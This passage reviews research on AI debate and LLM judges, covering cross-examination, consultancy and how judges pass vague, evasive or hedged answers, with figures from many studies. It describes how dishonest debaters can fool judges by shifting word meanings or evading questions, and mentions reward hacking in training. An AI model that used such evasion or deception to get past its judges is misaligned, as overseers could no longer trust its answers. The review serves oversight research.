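In the writeup's simplest example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by saying that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the statement is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7. The honest debater asks a copy what "between" means and learns that the range excludes 5, so the statement is false. An answer that included 5 would have exposed the double counting.

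In the iceberg debate, the honest debater likewise asks copies of its opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice. If the copies say only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If they say both, it attacks the claim that the iceberg as a whole sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies disagree, it can quote the contradiction to the judge. Ten independent copies choosing between the two meanings at random would all agree only once in 512 times. Even a debater who gave the less usual answer just one time in ten would contradict itself within ten answers about 65 per cent of the time.

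In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long even to check. There is much less practical evidence. Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, the debaters go back and replay part of the debate whenever a cross-examination answer surprises the questioner, which requires some good faith from both sides. In another, which they hadn't tried, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers without having seen what happened in between. They describe cross-examination as promising in several practical examples, but they don't report that it got judges past the 90 per cent target.

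Barnes and colleagues also concede that a dishonest debater might be so evasive throughout that no answer is specific enough to attack or to contradict another. Asked about the iceberg, the copy might refuse to choose a meaning or say that neither is right. The honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge the evasive replies. The researchers argue that evasion should also weaken a debater's own case, which needs specific claims. A debater who has told a questioner that it isn't really correct to call a claim true or false shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. The researchers were hopeful about this but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

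Barnes and colleagues' argument seems strongest when the dishonest debater has to prove something. It is weaker when confusing the judge is enough, and they separately worry about debaters who stall or create confusion to force a draw. The argument also depends on how the judge treats evasive replies. Their instructions tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and to rule against a debater on compelling evidence of lying or misleading. A reply such as "The question is framed in the wrong way" is not compelling evidence of either, and is sometimes fair. If a judge gives such replies the benefit of the doubt, evasion can help a debater in cross-examination for the same reason it can raise the score of a single graded answer.

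### When the judge hears only one side

Later researchers mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer unopposed. Experimenters usually assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right 50 per cent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the judge's position resembles that of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

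*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced the comparison of debate with consultancy using human experts and judges. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer. The experts had read a science-fiction story and could quote short passages, while the judges, who hadn't read it, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This is the study's closest measure of evasion, but a consultant who withheld evidence was still defending a specific answer rather than giving an unclear one.

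The gap was larger with AI judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions and found that AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time with debate and 54 per cent with consultancy, barely better than chance. Making the consultants more persuasive lowered accuracy further.

A large part of the explanation is that the AI judge agreed with almost anyone who argued unopposed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that its GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time. Michael's talk on this research, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), also gives a figure of about 90 per cent. Half of the consultants defended wrong answers, so a judge that agrees 90 per cent of the time must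 accept at least 80 per cent of those wrong answers, even if it accepts every right one.

Arnesen and colleagues found that the same model agreed with a lone advocate 72 per cent of the time, even before they trained the advocate to persuade it. This implies that it accepted at least 44 per cent of wrong answers. They then retrained the judge on human verdicts to make it less agreeable. The retrained judge was 68 per cent accurate in consultancy and 77 per cent accurate in debate.

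*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tests a case in which the advocate picks its own answer. Weak judges did slightly better with consultancy, where one advocate argues alone, than with debate when the advocate had picked the correct answer, but much worse when it had picked a wrong one.

These results show leniency towards advocates, which is a different fault from benefit-of-the-doubt bias. The advocates argued for definite answers, and nobody compared clear arguments with unclear ones. A judge that accepts most confident falsehoods might also accept most evasions, or it might reject them because an evasive advocate gives it less to agree with. The 90 per cent figure also comes from one older model facing its most persuasive opponents.

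The experiments give only limited support to the idea that an opponent would expose a switch in meaning. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from both sides when neither advocate had seen the other's. Accuracy was 75 per cent, only two points below full debate, and debates with one round of speeches did as well as debates with two. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from hearing both cases rather than from the replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a similar pattern with newer models. Adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings, but removing later rebuttals made no measurable difference. An opponent can expose a debater who changes a word's meaning under challenge only by replying after the change, and these results suggest that such replies have little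 effect on the judge.

Letting the judge ask questions may not solve this either. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. Such questions lack the main advantage of cross-examination because the debater answering them knows how the debate has gone.

### How newer protocols treat ambiguity

None of the newer experiments directly tests evasive debaters, though several of the protocols have rules that leave less room for evasion. A direct test would have the same debater defend the same wrong answers both plainly and evasively, and compare how often each approach fooled the judge.

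The most explicit rule, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), requires each debater to keep its argument consistent with a broader stance. The debaters were Claude Opus 4.5 models arguing about scientific and technological developments that most people don't know well. The researchers worried that the models, whose training encourages truthfulness, would drift towards the same position and express it in different words. In one example, a debater claims that American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s supported exploratory research, while its opponent claims that the policy restricted an existing market. Without the rule, the first debater could concede that supersonic airliners were already flying and still call the policy exploratory. Under the rule, it also has to maintain that such aircraft never existed,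 which gives the opponent something definite to attack.

Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent in this study, but its effect on AI judges was mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Because the rule applied throughout, these figures don't show how much the rule helped.

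Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, chose a task that made evasion difficult. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems while a critic, played by the same model, argued that its solutions were wrong. A weaker judge ruled on the final answer, which the solver had to put in a box or lose reward. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic. But a solver can't shift the meaning of a boxed number, so the result is weak evidence about questions that need an answer in prose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has a similar limitation. Its critics had to agree or disagree with an answer before the speeches began and couldn't change sides, and the answers were computer programs or solutions to grid puzzles.

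Word limits can stop debaters from winning through sheer length, but they can also make it harder to show the judge what a claim means. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they also kept critics from explaining themselves clearly. In the 2019 debates, tight limits were one reason why honest debaters couldn't clear up ambiguous terms.

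*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of slippery argument. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In most of these debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to exploit a bias, using early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Across all four tactics, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effect of an average rewrite may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The study shows that an opponent doesn't fully protect human judges from rhetoric. This makes it plausible that ambiguity would work too, but the study didn't test vagueness or evasion, and its seven fallacies didn't include equivocation, which is using a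 word in two senses.

Theoretical work still includes cross-examination but has moved on to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with an error that neither debater can find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses both. It describes cross-examination as erasing an opponent's memory of the debate so far and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. Asking what the sentences mean doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because every sentence in it may be clear.

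*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a protocol whose scoring aims to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. One debater breaks its argument into subclaims, and the other assigns each of them a probability (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. Under its protocol, honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the honest debater can find a flawed subclaim for the judge on each individual question, whereas the earlier protocol works only on average. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a form of cross-examination in which one debater must state a probability in every round, and the other either accepts it or stops the debate to challenge it.

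Requiring debaters to give probabilities rules out some kinds of evasion, since "it depends what you mean" isn't a probability. But a claim with a probability attached can still be ambiguous. "The iceberg's displacement increases" deserves a probability near 1 if it refers to the ice alone and near 0 if it includes the air. This ambiguity can't arise in the formal model of *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, because each probability concerns the next binary digit in a computation. In an ordinary-language debate, someone has to settle what a claim means first. Buhl and colleagues assume that human judgements will reward correct answers reliably enough for training to work. A judge who accepts a subclaim whenever some reading of it is true would violate that assumption, even if both debaters had stated their probabilities honestly.

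## Judges compared with human graders

Most judges grade finished answers without any debate. Researchers usually check such a judge by having people grade the same answers and treating the human labels as correct. A lenient judge passes a large share of both the unacceptable answers (a high false-positive rate) and the acceptable ones (a high true-positive rate). A strict judge has low rates for both. Researchers have found judges of both kinds, and a judge's leniency seems to depend largely on whether it has a correct answer to compare with.

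### How often judges pass wrong answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) chose an easy grading task so that disagreements would reflect the judges' faults rather than the difficulty of grading. Nine models answered 400 quiz questions, and eleven language models marked each answer correct or incorrect using a list of accepted answers. Three people graded a sample of 1,200 answers, and each agreed with the majority verdict about 98.5 per cent of the time.

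Their statistical model describes a judge with two numbers. With probability $P_c$ the judge gives the right verdict. Otherwise it ignores the answer's merits and says "correct" with probability $P_+$, which Thakur and colleagues call its leniency bias. A wrong answer can pass only when the judge ignores the merits, so

$$\text{false-positive rate} = (1 - P_c) \times P_+$$

For Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, this gives 0.34 × 0.99, or 34 per cent. For JudgeLM-7B, a small model that its developers trained to judge, it gives 0.32 × 0.19, or 6 per cent. The same reasoning gives the share of right answers that a judge rejects, $(1 - P_c)(1 - P_+)$.

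| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

The two numbers describe a judge's errors but not their causes. Solving the equations gives $P_c$ as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and $P_+$ as the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. Any judge that does better than chance fits the model perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that judges say "correct" when in doubt. $P_+$ also measures only the balance between the two kinds of error. It is higher for Llama3-70B than for Mistral-7B, even though Llama3-70B passes fewer than half as many wrong answers.

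JudgeLM-7B looks like a strict exception, but at least one of its reported figures is probably wrong. People passed about 70 per cent of answers. At that rate, a $P_c$ of 0.68 and a $P_+$ of 0.19 imply that JudgeLM passed about 54 per cent. But the scores in the same paper show that it passed about 75 per cent, and that it passed more answers than people did for eight of the nine models being graded. For Llama2-70B, the same calculation gives 80 per cent, close to the reported 79 per cent.

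A judge can be lenient even when its average score is accurate. GPT-4 Turbo passed 9 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 4 per cent of right ones, but right answers were more than twice as common, so the errors nearly cancelled out. It scored most of the nine models slightly lower than the human graders did.

These judges are now several generations old. *Beyond Consensus* found much greater leniency in somewhat newer models on a harder task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same fourteen then judged all of the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts also labelled the feedback written by six of the models, which took about 200 hours for the five that were new to the dataset.

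Most of the judges passed more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. The paper calls this combination agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5 per cent, but passed the fewest valid ones, 83.8 per cent. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges. In Thakur and colleagues' terms, a judge that passed 96 per cent of valid comments and caught 25 per cent of invalid ones would have a $P_c$ of 0.21 and a $P_+$ of 0.95.

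Overall accuracy makes such a judge look good because only about 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid. The judge in that example would be right 90.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for one that passed every comment without reading it.

### Judges that are stricter than people

The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was stricter than people. GPT-4o both answered questions about Korean fire-safety law and graded the answers against official replies from the National Fire Agency. It wrongly rejected answers in 10.8 per cent of all cases and wrongly passed them in 0.9 per cent. These results give a $P_+$ of about 0.18. That is almost the same as the doubtful figure for JudgeLM, but the full table of verdicts supports this one.

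The paper attributes the judge's strictness partly to its rejection of underspecified answers. It also gives nearly the opposite reason, that the official replies were often brief and the judge penalised answers for giving more detail. The printed example fits this second reason. Someone asked where fire detectors are unnecessary on a vehicle ramp open to the outside air. The official reply suggested one exemption that might apply and advised consulting the local fire station, while the model listed eight. The judge marked the model's answer wrong, but people marked it right. The instructions may also have contributed, since they required an answer "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer".

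The judge's few lenient errors involved generic answers. In one case, the question was when a military building with no recorded approval date needs its first inspection. The official answer was to get the date from the Ministry of National Defence, but the model's answer was only to check the regulations or ask the fire chief. The judge passed this answer, although human graders did not. A judge can therefore be strict on average and still give some vague answers too much credit, but these errors occurred in only 0.9 per cent of cases, which is too few to establish a pattern.

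A judge with a reference answer can be too strict because the reference is incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested three judges that were given lists of accepted answers to short factual questions. Human graders labelled 400 answers by looking up the facts instead of consulting the lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges deducted an average of 0.16 to 0.20 points from right answers and gave wrong ones an average of only 0.03 to 0.07. An earlier sample included 26 answers that people judged correct but the dataset labelled wrong. Judges given only the lists scored these answers about 0.3 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

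Feng and colleagues also ran some of their graders twice. The verdicts most likely to change were "cannot judge" and intermediate ones, such as a finding that an answer was coarser than the reference. Between 79 and 89 per cent of the answers that received "cannot judge" were correct, so giving those answers the benefit of the doubt would usually have been right.

Checking against a known answer can also stop a model from benefiting from rambling. *Grading the Grader* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels on 153 answers from a data-analysis system. None of the graders passed any of the 81 answers that people had rejected. In 94 other cases, the system earned credit only after a follow-up prompt. Even the most lenient grader rejected 83 per cent of the system's earlier replies to those questions, because they were so wordy that it couldn't find a number in them.

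Judges without a reference tend to be generous. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that found that such judges score wrong answers generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that twelve judges' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and suggests that most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone.

But a reference answer doesn't guarantee strictness, especially for long answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded other models' written work for a Polish legal exam. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave every piece a higher score than the human examiners did and failed to separate much better work from much worse. Its marks for style were close to the examiners', but it overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they had identified. Checking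 an essay against a model answer is harder than checking a name against a list, because the judge must decide, for each point, whether a loosely worded passage really makes it.

### Errors on unclear answers

Overall pass rates can show that a judge is lenient, but not that unclear answers are the reason. In *Beyond Consensus*, for example, human experts found 453 invalid comments, of which 362 made incorrect suggestions and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. The study had no category for vague feedback, and it counted redundant comments, such as plain explanations of the code, as valid. The judges were lenient towards false claims, but the study doesn't show how they treated vague ones.

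Finding the cause requires separate error rates for different kinds of answer, which Thakur and colleagues provide for two of their best judges. They manually sorted the mistakes in 900 outputs from a small Llama model and counted how many of each kind the judges correctly rejected. The table below gives the remainder, the share each judge wrongly passed.

| Kind of wrong answer | Passed by GPT-4 Turbo | Passed by Llama3-70B |
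|---|---|---|
| names a wrong person or thing | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| underspecified | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| lists too few items | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| lists too many items | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| other, such as "I do not know" | 80.0% | 60.0% |

Human graders were instructed to mark underspecified answers wrong, such as "December" instead of "December 20". If they followed that rule, $h$ is zero for these answers, and the bias $g - h$ is about 66 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 77 for Llama3-70B. Among comparisons with human graders, this is the most direct evidence of benefit-of-the-doubt bias. Such answers could account for most of a judge's leniency even if they were rare. For example, if one wrong answer in ten were underspecified and the rest named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo would pass 8 per cent of wrong answers overall, close to the 9 per cent in the earlier table. About four-fifths of the wrong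 answers it passed would be underspecified.

The actual share of underspecified answers is unclear. The paper puts it at 37.3 per cent, but its shares for the five kinds of answer add up to about 131 per cent, so either some answers belong to more than one kind or the paper contains a misprint.

A bigger problem is that the judges may not have had the same rule as the human graders. Thakur and colleagues say their judge prompts drew on the human guidelines, but the prompt they print for the main comparison asks only whether the response is correct, given the references, and doesn't mention underspecified answers. Their example of an underspecified answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers after the last three names, which many teachers would accept. Part of the 66 points may therefore reflect different views of how much detail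 an answer needs. The researchers did try a prompt that included the rule, and the best judges' overall agreement with people rose only slightly, but they don't give separate results for underspecified answers under that prompt.

Underspecified answers also tend to resemble the reference answer. "December" shares a word with "December 20", while a wrong name may share nothing with the reference. A judge that rewards this resemblance would produce the same pattern even if it didn't favor vague answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test judges on vague answers that look nothing like the reference, such as "in the winter".

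The high pass rates for "I do not know" should be read with even more caution, because they come from a miscellaneous category that made up about 1 per cent of the errors. The percentages are consistent with a group of only five answers. In a separate test, Thakur and colleagues replaced every answer with "Yes" or "Sure", and some judges, notably Llama2-70B, passed a significant number of them. The researchers suspect that a judge with nothing relevant to grade may grade one of the reference answers instead. If so, these passes result from confusion about the task rather than leniency.

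Evidence from other fields is mixed and less precise. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, people strongly penalised missing information that GPT-4o and another judge tended to overlook. A judge that doesn't notice omissions will probably also give vague answers too much credit, although an answer can omit a warning without being vague.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. AI judges assessing feedback on student essays rejected some valid comments that were vague but grounded in the student's writing. The researchers read all 448 human-written comments that the judges had flagged as invalid and found that they included personal praise for the student and terse corrections such as "comma after to", both of which were less common in model-written feedback. The judges may have been penalising an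 unfamiliar style as much as vagueness. If so, vague comments in a language model's usual style might have done better. The study doesn't test this.

### When the absence of a false claim counts as a pass

A judge can recognise that an answer is evasive and pass it anyway. An AI safety researcher found an example while reading thirty of a judge's verdicts. The judge's task was to look for false claims about a particular subject, but the answer discussed something else. In its written explanation, the judge correctly noted that the answer had failed to address the subject, but passed it because an answer with no claims about the subject contained no false ones.

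One case can't show how common this is, but it does show that better reading comprehension won't always help, because the judge had understood the answer. The pass counts as benefit-of-the-doubt bias if careful graders with the same instructions would fail the response because they realised the question was meant to get an answer. If they too would apply the rule literally, $g$ and $h$ are equal and the fault lies in the instructions.

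The researcher thought that requiring answers to address the question would only partly solve the problem, since no set of rules can anticipate every case and a judge must sometimes choose between a rule's wording and its purpose. The researcher also argued that a judge that sticks to the wording will undercount failures, so the true failure rate is at least as high as the reported one. That holds only if the judge doesn't also reject good answers, and the judge of fire-safety answers often rejected them.

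Giving a grader a reference answer doesn't always stop it from crediting evasive answers. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five answers to one question in a test of how well models use records of past conversations. In each, the model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The automated grader accepted all five. A grader that checks only for the right content will credit it even when the model hasn't presented it as the answer.

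Models seem fairly good at spotting unclear answers when that is their only task. The system in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) combines several language-model verdicts to classify politicians' replies under the three-way scheme described earlier. Across two datasets, it labelled 34 of 323 ambivalent replies (11 per cent) as clear and 41 of 164 clear replies (25 per cent) as ambivalent, so it was more likely to be too strict than too lenient. Its finer labels were less reliable. On the first dataset, two of the underlying models correctly identified only 53 per cent of replies that dodged the question, compared with more than 80 per cent of open refusals.

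The researchers built this system to detect evasion, so an ordinary judge may do worse. Still, its results and the hand-checked verdict suggest that some of the excess credit comes from the rule that turns a judge's reading of an answer into a score.

### How far to trust the human labels

Calling a judge lenient assumes that the people it disagrees with are right. An audit by Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, shows how hard it can be to establish whether they are. They had built an automated examiner for a small university course on AI. Students typed their answers to one model, while a hidden evaluator using GPT-5.2 updated its assessment after every message and based the final grade on that running record. The evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts.

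After the course ended, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5 grade the finished transcripts from scratch with the same rubric. It gave only two top grades and matched the original grade 35 per cent of the time. To check whether the change of model was responsible, they repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, which also matched the original grades only about a third of the time. The two new sets of grades matched each other exactly in 65 per cent of cases and were within one grade of each other in 39 of 40. The disagreement with the original grades therefore came mainly from the method of grading, not the model.

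The rubric gave full credit for knowledge that students volunteered and partial credit for knowledge that emerged only after specific questions. The turn-by-turn evaluator often gave full credit for both. Challen and Zilles reproduced the error with a simulated student who knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. The original system gave this student the top grade, but a fresh reading of the whole transcript produced the third of four grades. The evaluator's guidance to the interviewer had also included terms from the reference material. In earlier tests, a simulated student who knew nothing and gave very short replies received the lowest grade. The evaluator in the audit seems to have been lenient about who supplied the knowledge, which isn't evidence that vague answers scored well.

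Challen and Zilles then graded ten transcripts themselves without seeing the machine's grades. They gave the same grade on six and were two grades apart on one. One author was more generous than both fresh regrades, while the other, who had designed the rubric, was stricter and closer to them. The original grades fell within the range, at its lenient end. Challen and Zilles conclude that their audit establishes systematic disagreement between graders but not which of them is right.

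The choice of human grader can reverse the direction of the apparent bias. In the Thai bar-exam case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, while the three AI judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The judges were at least 4.5 points too generous compared with the strictest examiner, but between 1 and 2.5 points too harsh compared with the other two.

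People also disagree with each other more about ambiguous texts, so even an unbiased judge will disagree with human graders more often about unclear answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared thirteen models with human labellers across several studies. The researchers called a text clear if two people had given it the same label and ambiguous if they hadn't, then measured how well the models agreed with a third person. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

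## Experiments that add hedging to an answer

Comparing judges with people can show that a judge gives hedged answers low marks, but not that the hedging is the reason, because the hedged answers may also be worse. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine language models to say how sure they were while answering multiple-choice questions. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53 per cent of the time, and those that expressed doubt were right 32 per cent of the time. Even a judge that ignored hedging would therefore give the doubtful answers lower marks on average.

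Researchers isolate the effect of hedging by adding a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" to an answer, without otherwise changing the claim, and having the same judge grade both versions. If the score moves consistently, the added words are responsible. These experiments don't show whether judges prefer vague content, which needs a different test.

### The ideal order

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose how a reward model that is good at a task should rank four versions of an answer. Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, $+U$ an added expression of uncertainty, and $r$ the reward:

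$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

If asked when diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia, the possible answers from best to worst are "1648", "probably 1648", "probably 1659" and "1659". A hedge makes a right answer a little less useful, but it gives the reader some warning when the answer is wrong.

The signs allow ties, so a judge that checks only facts, passing both versions of 1648 and failing both versions of 1659, respects the order. So does a judge that prefers "1648" to "probably 1648". A judge breaks the order if it ranks a plain "1659" above either hedged answer. Ranking it above "probably 1648" rewards a false answer for sounding confident, and ranking it above "probably 1659" rewards bluffing over admitting uncertainty.

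### Early evidence of a penalty

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score only the openings of replies, such as "I think it's", to questions about the capitals of countries. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one should win 99.7 per cent of comparisons. But because the replies stopped before giving an answer, the test can't show whether the penalty for hedging would outweigh the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

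The human preferences used to train that reward model leaned slightly the same way. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts that people rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. This comparison did not hold content fixed, so some of the difference may reflect worse answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while models trained on human feedback did the reverse.

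Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, using the EMBER benchmark. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing, that people had already labelled right or wrong. GPT-4o then added hedges that language models commonly use. Five judges saw each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. These are the percentages of GPT-4's answers that the judges accepted.

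| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

The row above for GPT-4 Turbo combines the paper's separate results for its two question sets, which show a small penalty for hedging, like the other judges' results. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that preferred hedged answers, but its summary seems to have swapped this judge's results on right answers with those on wrong answers.

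Hedging made every judge stricter. The judges rejected more right answers but also more wrong ones, so they didn't give hedged wrong answers the benefit of the doubt. Hedging barely affected human graders. Nine people, three for each version of the same 100 answers, agreed with the original labels 87.3 per cent of the time on plain answers and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones.

The size of the penalty depended on which system wrote the answers as well as on the judge. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 percentage points for GPT-4's correct answers but by only 6.6 points for New Bing's.

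Lee and colleagues also showed the judges pairs of responses to 823 instructions, one right and one wrong, without a reference answer or the option of a tie. When neither response contained a hedge, GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 88.3 per cent when only the right response was hedged and rose to 96.2 per cent when only the wrong one was. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 46.8 per cent when only the right response was hedged, which is worse than random guessing. Hedging both responses changed no judge's accuracy by more than four percentage points.

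Adding a confident phrase such as "I am certain" to the right response also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, from 93.3 to 90.9 per cent. Part of the penalty for hedging may therefore apply to any remark about certainty, though hedges lowered accuracy more.

Such a penalty can reverse a ranking of models. Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's responses over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added hedging to GPT-4o's responses only, that share fell to 22.8 per cent.

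Asking the judge to reason first had mixed effects. When Llama-3-70B judged pairs in which the correct response was hedged, reasoning cut its loss of accuracy from 16.5 to 7.7 points. But when it graded GPT-4's correct answers one at a time, reasoning increased the loss from 3.0 to 13.6 points.

EMBER probably overstates the penalty for a mild hedge such as "probably", because about a fifth of its hedges could be read as refusals or denials. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" made up 10 per cent of the hedges and "I don't know" another 4 per cent. Both phrases normally introduce an abstention, so a judge that rejects "I don't know, but it was 1648" may have read it as a refusal to answer. "Seems unlikely", at 7 per cent, can sound like a denial of the claim.

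### How far the penalty persists

Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models still penalised hedging. They tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking and the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. The plain version of each reply was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions covered school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the reward models had no reference answers.

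Accuracy here is how often a reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows the drop for each reward model and how often hedged answers beat a plain wrong answer, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
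|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |

A reward model that could identify the right answers and followed the ideal order would have a figure near 100 in the middle percentage column and at least 50 in the last. Three of the five models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not. All five usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, although AllenAI's model did the opposite on one set of questions.

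The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it had little accuracy to lose, because even without hedges it ranked right answers above wrong ones only about half the time. Its results also show how much the earlier test on opening phrases exaggerated the effect of hedging. That test implied that a hedged reply would beat a plain one 0.3 per cent of the time, but with complete but wrong answers, the hedged version won about a third of the time.

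A reward model might reasonably prefer a hedge when it can't identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues checked this by separating the questions that each reward model ranked correctly from those it got wrong. Depending on the question set, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the right answer 93 to 100 per cent of the time on questions it had ranked correctly, and 87 to 100 per cent of the time on the others. In a related test, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers. The reward models' preferred labels correlated weakly with correctness, from about 0 to 0.35.

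Training with such a reward model would encourage a policy to drop "I think" whether or not its answer was right. The fault may be fairly shallow, since the researchers removed most of the penalty by adjusting the reward models' internal activations.

Badly written hedges can also make a judge appear to penalise hedging when it doesn't. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found this while building PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). In a pilot based on five questions, their judge accepted 19 of 20 right answers (95 per cent) in plain form and 12 of 20 (60 per cent) in hedged form. When they inspected the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous.

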